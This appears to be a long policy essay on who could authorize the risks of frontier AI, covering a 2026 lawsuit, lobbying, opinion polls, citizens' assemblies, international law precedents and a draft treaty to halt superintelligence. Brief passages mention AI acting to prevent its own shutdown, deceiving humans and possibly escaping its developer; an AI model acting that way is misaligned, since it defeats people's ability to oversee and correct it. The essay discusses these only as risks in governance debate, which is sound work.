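Congress had an official estimate of the worst case when it chose who would bear the cost, and AI companies have no such statute to point to. But even Duke Power could not have justified the danger to a neighbour by citing its court victory. The justices asked whether Congress had been irrational, not whether she had agreed to the danger or whether it was fair for her to bear it so that other people could have electricity. A law can pass that test and still be unjust. If Congress one day permits frontier AI and the courts uphold the permission, the companies' work will be lawful, but the people it endangers can still ask whether it is right.

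A court may have to consider AI risk without such a statute. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

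In *Cel-Tech*, which concerned the same body of law, the court held that a defendant can defeat a claim of unfair competition if another statute bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. The AI companies could cite SB 53, but that defence looks weak because a requirement to publish information does not clearly permit developers to endanger anyone.

The nonprofits may not have standing to sue. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and a risk of future death does not by itself meet that requirement. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert resources to fight the practice, which may help the nonprofits. If the judge dismisses the case for lack of standing, the companies will win without a ruling on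 whether the risk is justified.

A victory for the nonprofits would also be a strange way to settle the matter, since a judge would be applying a law about business practices to the survival of humanity. But elected legislators could reverse the ruling. If the court ordered a halt, the companies would have to ask Congress or the California legislature for permission to continue, and legislators would then have to vote on the risk itself.

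### Lobbying and election spending

Any American statute that permitted the risk would come from a political system in which AI companies and their investors spend heavily. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose first donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It opposed Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to support candidates in state elections. Estlund's doubt about wars decided under the influence of those most eager to fight applies here, because the people most eager to build AI help fund the campaigns of those who will regulate it.

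The industry's defenders reply that companies have a constitutional right to argue their case, and that legislators need to hear from people who understand the technology. They can also point to money on the other side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, and wealthy donors fund many of the organisations that want stricter rules. Leading the Future says it wants one national standard in place of conflicting state laws, which is a reasonable goal. The industry's allies also do not always win, as when 99 senators voted against the moratorium.

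If lobbying alone invalidated a law, few laws would be valid, and it is hard to prove that lobbying changed any particular outcome. For example, New York Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the RAISE Act after industry groups campaigned against it, but she also wanted the state's rules to match California's.

The argument that the absence of a law amounts to permission is much weaker when companies have lobbied to prevent one. A company that spends money to keep any limit from coming to a vote cannot then cite the missing law as evidence that the public accepted the danger. Persuading legislators to vote openly for an acceptable level of risk is different, because it produces a decision that the public can examine, made by people whom voters can remove.

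## What surveys of the public show, and whether opinion can authorize

No legislature has voted on how much catastrophic AI risk to accept, so critics of AI companies often cite opinion polls instead. Across these polls, most Americans say they want the companies to move more slowly and obey binding rules. Whether a majority wants them to stop depends on what other choices the pollster offers.

### What Americans tell pollsters

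In autumn 2025 the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that humans can control it and make it safe. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines these groups into a 64% majority, compared with the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible.

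That contrast leaves out some supporters. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 16% favour building superhuman AI under present conditions, including about 11% who would leave it to normal business processes. Opponents still outnumber supporters by four to one.

Austin cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The second result is hard to interpret because it combines AI development with data centre construction, and people may want to stop a nearby data centre without having any view on superintelligence. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that 63% of voters did not want an AI data centre near them and 13% did.

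Pollsters who are not campaigning for a ban have found similar unease. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,330 people, and the AP-NORC research centre interviewed 2,140 adults for the poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The table also includes Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

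| Survey | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 63%, too slowly 2%, about right 19%, not sure 16% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, too much 8%, about right 26% |
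| AP-NORC (Labow), September 2026 | Is AI in the United States developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8%, about right roughly 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

The number of Americans who fear extinction is harder to determine. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% "somewhat" concerned. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, close to the share who were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll. Quinnipiac also found that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

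### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows clearly how much support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the institute, which favours stricter rules for AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and gave them two options at a time. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

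A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least could consistently give these answers. Standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%, which makes them a Condorcet winner, an option that defeats every other one head to head. But a campaigner could cite accurate figures from the same survey to report either that most voters support a ban or that most reject one.

In another part of that survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This closely resembles the ban that only 21% had preferred to standards. Perhaps "smarter than humans" made people think of a more distant technology, and the standards option included measures to stop AI from evading human control. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, so researchers are wary of agree-or-disagree questions. Other weaknesses are that the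 respondents had volunteered for online panels and that the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which probably made it less attractive.

Other polls show the same pattern. When Quinnipiac offered four possible speeds for AI development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Yet 64% had supported an "immediate pause" in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where people judged each proposal separately. In the same survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

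Continued development also has majority support among some voters. According to the CNBC report, about 55% of Donald Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause.

Some pollsters have asked voters to weigh caution on AI against the risk of falling behind other countries. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 chose stricter rules even when pollsters suggested that China might take the lead. These results are evidence against the idea that Americans want safety only when it requires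 no sacrifice. They are weaker evidence of what people would choose if they believed that China was about to build superintelligence first.

### Knowledge, attention and use

Bryson Gillette asked people what AI systems could already do and sorted them by their scores. Among the highest scorers, 79% thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. A developer therefore can't easily dismiss the polls by saying that most people know little about AI.

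So ignorance does not seem to explain the opposition, though the test has a flaw. It treated as correct the claims that AI can already deceive humans and can act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believed alarming things about AI therefore scored higher, and they were, predictably, also more alarmed about the future. When knowledge is measured by experience instead of test scores, it is associated with more support for unrestricted development. 52% of people who work on AI and 39% of daily users supported it, although many in both groups also supported regulation.

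Few voters treat AI as a leading issue. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named it as a priority for the president and Congress in September 2026, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living. The figure again depends on the question. When Quinnipiac asked in June which issues mattered in choosing a member of the House, about four in ten mentioned AI data centres, according to Fortune (2026). A politician could reasonably conclude that a position on electricity prices would affect more votes than a position on the risk of extinction from AI.

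Boudreau found that 55% of Americans used AI at least once a week, while 51% viewed it unfavourably. Using a chatbot is not consent to the AI race, although supporters of the companies may argue that behaviour reveals what people want better than polls do. People can benefit from a technology and still want tighter rules for it. ABC News found that 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society.

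These attitudes can also change quickly. Boudreau reports that in December 2025, 49% viewed AI favourably and 41% unfavourably. Nine months later, 42% viewed it favourably and 51% unfavourably. Opposition to a data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 32% to 58% over the same period.

### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with about one in five Indians. Across the surveyed countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 27% trusted China.

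Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China and India, between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation. In emerging economies 57% were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Some respondents in China may have reported trust because they were wary of criticising a technology that the government promotes.

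The American polls don't show that people worldwide oppose superintelligence. Neither international survey included a question about whether anyone should build it, and a person's trust in a translation app doesn't show what chance of extinction she would accept.

### What a poll can settle

Suppose a mayor's pollster finds that 60% of a town's residents want an old street demolished. That result doesn't authorize the mayor to demolish it. The respondents perhaps answered in a minute between other tasks, and nobody told them they were deciding whether the street would be demolished. The council hasn't debated the plan, and the people who live on the street haven't had a hearing. If the demolition turns out badly, the respondents can't be voted out of office for it, because they don't hold one.

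A poll about superintelligence has the same limits. It records what a sample of people think, but nobody is bound by the result or appointed to act on it. Americans who want rules for AI also disagree about who should write them. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and in Gallup (2026) only 27% trusted businesses to use it responsibly. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. More than half of each group wanted treaties, intergovernmental organisations or non-profits to manage the risks, while about 26% of voters would leave the job to technology companies.

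In one sense, the companies' critics don't need polls to show that the companies lack authorization. The companies lack it because no public body has given it, and they would still lack it if everyone in America told a pollster that they strongly approved of AI. If polls cannot supply authorization, it may also seem unfair to use them as proof that it is missing.

Polls matter when a company claims that the public has tacitly accepted the risk, because that is a claim about people's attitudes, and surveys are among the best evidence of what people think. A company that infers permission from the public's behaviour has to explain why most people say in surveys that they want it to slow down. Polls would matter much less if legislators had actually decided the question. If Congress licensed frontier AI with a limit on the total risk, a poll showing public opposition would not cancel the licence,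 just as people still owe an unpopular tax until legislators repeal it.

Just over half of the Future of Life Institute's 64% would accept superhuman AI once humans can control it. They set that condition on *developing* the technology, while the companies propose to learn how to control it as they build it. This difference weakens a stronger reply that developers could make to the survey, which is that the companies and the public may want the same thing because every major developer says it wants to build AI safely. As long as someone in Evan Hubinger's position at Anthropic puts the risk of extinction above 10%, the company can hardly say that it has met the condition, and it would also be judging its own compliance.

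If 64% of Americans had instead favoured building superintelligence at once, anyone who thinks each person must consent would still object that the other 36% had not. A defender of democratic authorization would have a good reason to hold a vote, but the survey would not replace one. A company could commission surveys with different answer options until one produced a majority, and it would never have to publish the others. Permission based on opinion would also change as opinion changed, but a company could not undo a catastrophe.

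A favourable poll is more useful to those who judge risks by expected results, because surveys can measure how much people value longer lives or fear for their grandchildren. They would treat the poll as evidence about benefits and harms, not as permission.

### Asking a random sample to deliberate

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to fix the worst faults of ordinary surveys. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members receive briefing papers that both sides have checked, question experts who disagree, and talk in small groups. Assembly members then usually write recommendations together, whereas members of a deliberative poll privately fill in the same questionnaire before and after this process.

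These methods have advantages for a question like AI risk. A voter in an electorate of 150 million has almost no influence on the result, so they have little reason to spend a week studying the issue, while one of 200 assembly members has both the time and the incentive. Members need no campaign donations, which makes them harder to lobby than legislators. A group that spends several days on the question can also consider conditions and alternatives that don't fit into a survey.

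AI companies have used similar methods, but on narrower questions. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000, under the name "democratic inputs to AI", for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. It said the results would not be binding, at least at first. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, began running "alignment assemblies" the same year. In one, with OpenAI, about 1,000 Americans ranked the risks of AI, and another produced the public principles for Anthropic's Claude. Later in 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave.

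Governments have also consulted small groups of citizens about AI. In 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends advising on Europe's AI policy. None of the organizers of these exercises asked participants whether companies should build superintelligence or pause.

South Korea has put a question of that kind about nuclear power to a random sample. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in suspended work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and promised to follow the verdict of a citizens' panel. In an initial survey of about 20,000 people, 37% wanted to resume construction, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. The panel studied the issue for about a month and met for a final three-day session. Of the 471 people who finished, 59.5% voted to resume and 40.5% to stop. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government restarted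 construction and kept its policy of moving away from nuclear energy.

Both sides gained supporters as undecided people made up their minds, but the side in favour of building gained more. This gives campaigners reason to be less sure that an informed public would reject superintelligence. The public might vote for a pause, or for licences and a limit on the risk, or decide that the medical benefits are worth some danger.

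### Whether a sample can consent for everyone else

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such bodies the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she examines supporters' claims that the members are representative of the population and that deliberation improves their views by removing ignorance and prejudice. Lafont points out that the more deliberation improves the members' views, the less representative those views become. After a week of hearings, the members hold opinions that most of their fellow citizens do not share, because those citizens did not take part.

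Everyone else would then have to accept the result without having followed the reasons for it, which Lafont calls blind deference. They could not vote the members out, and they have no particular reason to think they would have sided with the majority rather than with the 40% who disagreed. If 500 patients chosen at random agreed to an experimental treatment after a thorough briefing, their doctor could not give it to the other patients in the hospital.

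Juries are only a partial precedent for letting an assembly chosen by lottery decide for the public. Twelve jurors do decide on behalf of the whole community, but they apply a law made by elected legislators to one defendant, and higher courts can often correct their mistakes. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, offers a deeper defence of such assemblies in *Open Democracy* (2020), arguing that a lottery treats citizens as equals because each has the same chance of being chosen. The chances are equal, but for an assembly of 1,000 drawn from about 260 million American adults, each person's chance is one in 260,000. Someone who is never chosen may find that a poor substitute for a say in whether to risk her life.

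British Columbia's experience supports Lafont's point that a citizens' assembly may no longer mirror public opinion once its members have deliberated. In 2004 an assembly of 160 citizens spent most of a year studying voting systems, then recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7% of the province's voters supported it, short of the 60% the government required. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39% did.

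Lafont would keep assemblies because she thinks citizens can use their findings to challenge a government, or to warn the public that an issue deserves more attention than it gets. For AI, an assembly that called for a pause could do this by showing that opposition persists after people study the evidence and arguments. A vote to go ahead would also be useful evidence, but the companies could not treat it as the public's permission.

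Ireland has combined deliberation with a referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended that the law allow abortion, and 64% of the members who voted supported access without restriction on the reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in May 2018 the electorate voted by 66% to 34% to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly on AI could likewise work out which systems a vote should cover and what limit on the risk to propose, and the electorate could then accept or reject the proposal.

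## How an international authorization could be given or refused

Ireland could put its assembly's proposal to a referendum, but there is no world electorate to vote on AI risk. A joint decision would therefore have to come from governments, at least at first. Governments already have some rules for activities in one country that endanger people in another. They have also dealt with two technologies that critics thought could harm the whole planet, a particle collider and solar geoengineering.

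### What a state already owes to people abroad

The Trail Smelter ruling banned cross-border injury, a principle lawyers call the no-harm rule. The tribunal applied it only where "clear and convincing evidence" established the injury. Existing damage, such as dead trees, can meet that standard, but nobody can produce such evidence for a catastrophe that has not happened.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply the duty before the damage occurs. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts, preferred prevention because compensation often cannot restore what an accident destroys. The articles cover activities with either a high probability of significant harm abroad or a low probability of disastrous harm. The test for risk is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known,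 so a company could not escape the rules by sincerely underestimating the danger.

Suppose an American company plans to train a model far stronger than any now in use. If the articles applied, the process would run as follows.

1. The United States would have to require its own permission before the training run began, and again before any major change to it.
2. Before giving permission, it would need an assessment of the possible harm to people abroad. The company could carry this out, but the government would have to accept responsibility for the conclusions.
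3. If the assessment showed a significant risk, the United States would notify every country likely to be affected, share the technical information and wait up to six months for replies.
4. Any of those countries could ask for consultations. The governments would have to look in good faith for precautions they could all accept, and consider whether the company could get the same benefits in a safer way.
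5. The governments would also inform the public, abroad as well as at home, and find out what people thought.
6. If the consultations failed, the United States could still let the company go ahead, provided it took the other countries' interests into account.

Under the last step, Nigeria would get a hearing but no veto. The Commission chose this because these activities are usually lawful and important to the host country, and a neighbour might block them in bad faith. This is sensible for a dam. The articles demand more care for riskier activities, but the host country still decides, even when the activity could kill everyone in the neighbouring country.

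A government could also argue that the articles do not apply to AI, since they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission chose this phrase to exclude disputes over interest rates and other economic policies. The government might say that a training run produces only numbers in a computer. But the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile suggests a reply. The articles do not cover a stockpile merely because someone might use the weapons in a war, but they may cover it because the explosives could go off by accident. By the same reasoning, the articles might not cover a model that terrorists could misuse, but there is a good case that they would cover one that might escape its developer and kill people.

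Even then, the United States could withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which covers much of what other countries would want to know about a frontier model. It would still have to tell those countries about the general risk and the kind of harm they might suffer.

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. Some of the duties bind states anyway. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that general international law requires a state to assess industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border. The case concerned a pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed on its river border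 with Argentina. The court found that Uruguay had broken a treaty between the two countries by failing to notify Argentina properly, but it let the mill keep running.

The Espoo Convention of 1991 makes a similar procedure binding in most of Europe and a few countries beyond it. A government planning a listed project, such as an oil refinery or a nuclear reactor, must notify the neighbouring countries that the project may seriously affect and take "due account" of their comments. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain should have notified other countries about its Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, but construction continued. The list does not include AI training. China has not joined the convention, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

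Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires more than this. They cite the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. They conclude that this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Lawyers still dispute how far the principle binds states. If the argument succeeds, a government that does not regulate its AI companies is breaking the law, but one that regulates them carefully could meet its duty without giving foreigners any part in the decision.

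### The collider that critics said could destroy the Earth

CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at energies no laboratory had reached before. Its council approved the machine in 1994. According to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), the council consists of delegates from the member states, which numbered 20 at the time of the ruling, and normally decides by simple majority. Those 20 countries had about 7% of the world's population. Some critics thought the other 93% were in danger too, because they feared the collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it swallowed the planet.

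Two men sued in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop CERN's collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the judge dismissed the case because American involvement was too small to bring the project under the environmental law the plaintiffs relied on. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The judge accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but said it belonged in the political process. Americans could use that process to influence their own government's spending, but not to vote on whether CERN switched the machine on.

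An appeal also failed. In a decision printed in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the judges ruled that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle anyone to sue. They added that a victory would have changed nothing, because the American government did not control CERN and the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

A woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked German courts to make her government press for lower collision energies. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that the constitutional court rejected her complaint because she could not give a "coherent account" of how the disaster she feared would happen. A higher administrative court in Münster later also rejected her claims, relying on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole,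 Court Says*.

The German ruling helps critics of AI more than its result suggests. The court held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Harm on an apocalyptic scale must be practically excluded, judged by the current state of science and technology. If experts cannot fully rule out such harm, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any part it plays in the activity. Citizens have to accept only the uncertainty that no science could remove.

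The collider passed this test because cosmic rays have been causing similar high-energy collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth. No comparable evidence exists for superintelligence, and a risk of 10%, or even 0.1%, is not practically excluded. A court that accepted the insiders' estimates and applied the German test would find that the state had a duty to act. But the German court also left the weighing of scientific evidence to the government, and Germany has limited means of influencing a company in California.

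The case also shows why it matters who assesses the risk. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) describes an earlier dispute over a collider on Long Island. In 1999 two groups of physicists concluded that it was safe, but a Cambridge physicist later found that both reports contained serious mathematical errors that understated the risk. One group worked at CERN, which was planning similar experiments. The physicist Francesco Calogero complained that many colleagues cared more about the public-relations effect of their statements than about complete objectivity. The errors did not show that the collider was dangerous, and it ran from 2000 until early 2026 without a disaster. But the public had relied on calculations by people who wanted such experiments to go ahead. AI companies now test their own models with a similar interest in the outcome.

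### Who may refuse solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2009 Steve Rayner and four colleagues proposed the Oxford Principles for governing research on this and other forms of geoengineering. Under one principle, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, obtain their prior informed consent. Rayner and his colleagues thought national or local agreement might be enough for a machine that captures carbon dioxide. They thought spraying particles would probably need global agreement, but did not specify who could give it.

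More than a decade later, the principle was tested when Harvard scientists planned a small experiment for a project called SCoPEx. It was to begin with a balloon flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. That flight would only have tested equipment, though a later one might have released up to two kilograms of particles. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted the Saami and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without launching anything.

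The flight posed almost no danger to the Saami. They objected to where the research might lead, and the organisers respected their objection even though the Saami had no legal veto. People who object to a training run are often in a similar position, because the next model may be harmless even if the programme it belongs to is not. But the Saami could put pressure on a launch site because it was close to their homes, and someone in Lagos has no similar way to put pressure on a data centre in Texas.

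Stopping the most open researchers may also favour those who attract less attention. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that visible experiments have met strong opposition, and some have been cancelled, while similar work advances in less visible settings. An AI company that honestly announced a 10% risk and asked for permission could likewise be stopped while companies that kept quiet continued, so a rule requiring permission would have to apply to them too.

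In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that the need for states and their citizens to consent to solar geoengineering is not absolute and can be overridden. Their title suggests one reason, that a state might have to earn its authority to refuse. For instance, a country that kept burning coal while rising seas flooded islands would have a weak claim to block an attempt to save them.

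This argument is serious in the case of geoengineering, because a refusal would leave other people in a danger that already exists. It is weaker for AI. Refusing superintelligence would leave people with the diseases they already have, but the danger of a catastrophe comes from building it. If a country can lose its right to refuse by helping to create the emergency, the countries with the weakest claim to that right are those that started the AI race, and Nigeria is not one of them.

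Governments have no procedure for approving or forbidding solar geoengineering worldwide. *Who opposes solar geoengineering* describes growing support for an international agreement not to use it. In 2026, the American Geophysical Union announced a platform where researchers can voluntarily disclose their plans, funding and consultations, but the platform does not authorize or prohibit research.

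### What governments have set up for AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on non-military AI. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and researchers, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

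Neither the panel nor the dialogue can authorize or forbid a training run. The panel could still give voters and governments an account of the risk not written by the companies, and they would need one to make any informed decision.

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A secretary-general can propose such a framework and bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, but only governments can give it force. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor would have to continue the effort.

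The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, has fewer supporters and is not binding either. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the Call would give nobody the power to refuse a model even if they had.

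One binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues point out that it does not specifically address the risk of extinction. At the end of 2026, then, no international body can approve or forbid a frontier model.

### Five ways to decide

The most detailed plan for such a body is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The table compares this plan with four other procedures.

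| Procedure | Who has a say | Who can block a decision | How long it might take | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty among leading AI states | Governments that join | Any leading state that stays out | Months to many years | National laws, inspections and sanctions, if the treaty includes them |
| UN General Assembly resolution | 193 governments with one vote each | A third of those voting, on important questions | Months | It is a recommendation |
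| UN Security Council resolution | 15 governments | The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France | Weeks, if those five agree | It can bind every UN member, with sanctions or force |
| Global citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Governments, by ignoring the result | About a year | None of its own |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The United States and China at first | Either of them | Stages, with no fixed date | Chip inspections, then sanctions, then disruption of forbidden projects |

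A few powers can agree on a treaty quickly once they want one. After years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in July 1963 to agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban took effect that October and protected people around the world who had no part in the talks. But France and China refused to join, and China tested a weapon in the atmosphere as late as 1980.

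The General Assembly includes almost every government but represents the world's people badly. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority, though they have less than a tenth of the world's population. Powerful states can also ignore the result. In 2017, 122 states voted at a UN conference to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no country that has such weapons has joined it.

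The Security Council can act faster and with more force. In 2004 it required every UN member to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists. If the United States and China agreed to stop building superintelligence, and the other three permanent members did not object, a similar resolution could extend the ban to every country within weeks. But any permanent member can veto a resolution, so the Council would probably do nothing if either country wanted to continue.

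A citizens' assembly would represent individuals more evenly. An assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would include about 42 Americans and 29 Nigerians. In 2021 organisers brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change online, and presented the group's conclusions at the UN summit in Glasgow. Governments were free to disregard those conclusions. They could also disregard the conclusions of an assembly on AI, and Lafont's objection to letting a small group decide for everyone else would apply to it too. Members from countries that punish dissent might also be afraid to say what they thought. Still, the assembly's proposals could help governments decide what to put in a treaty.

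A veto, like a two-thirds rule, favours whatever happens when a vote fails. Giving many countries a veto is therefore dangerous when the vote is on imposing a halt, because any one of them can block it. It is much better when the vote is on ending a halt, because the halt continues if any of them objects.

### How a halt might work

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which Europe's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems, and companies could still build specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

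The treaty would also restrict research, which is its most controversial feature. The authors cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only about 10²² in a little over four years, and a company could train it without approval. To prevent this, inspectors would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that permitted runs used only known methods. The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

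They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. That may be changing, since Amodei now supports a verifiable global pause that includes China. They suggest starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding restrictions in stages, but warn that every delay lets more chips spread and makes secret projects harder to find.

Two governments acting as a council can reasonably claim the authority to stop their own companies, because governments need less authority to refrain from endangering people than to endanger them. Pressing other countries to obey is harder to justify. Some would join only under the threat of sanctions, and their citizens would have had no say in rules that restrict what they may build and study. The United States and China could answer that a project in any country would endanger everyone. That is a good reason to prevent such a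 project, but it would be more persuasive if the other countries had helped write the rules.

The same council should not be able to end the halt by itself. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might require years of success in alignment research and agreement among experts that the methods work. Those conditions concern safety, and a separate vote would still have to decide whether people accepted the remaining risk. That vote could follow the EU's rule for many of its laws, which need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Applied to the UN, this rule would require the agreement of 107 of the 193 members, with about 5.3 billion people. Neither the smallest states nor the largest could approve the risk alone, although India and China together have about 35% of the world's people and could come close to blocking approval.

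An international vote would be slow, and the delay would harm patients waiting for treatments. It would also include governments that their citizens cannot remove, so it would be only a rough substitute for those citizens' consent. But it would come closer than any existing procedure to giving a nurse in Lagos a say in the decision.

### The danger of a global licensing body

A body that could decide who may build the most capable AI would itself be dangerous. It would know where the world's advanced chips were and which researchers had the skills to use them. Officials could abuse that knowledge to favour their own countries, and governments could abuse it to spy on their critics. If the body could also approve a superintelligence, whoever controlled it might gain power over everyone.

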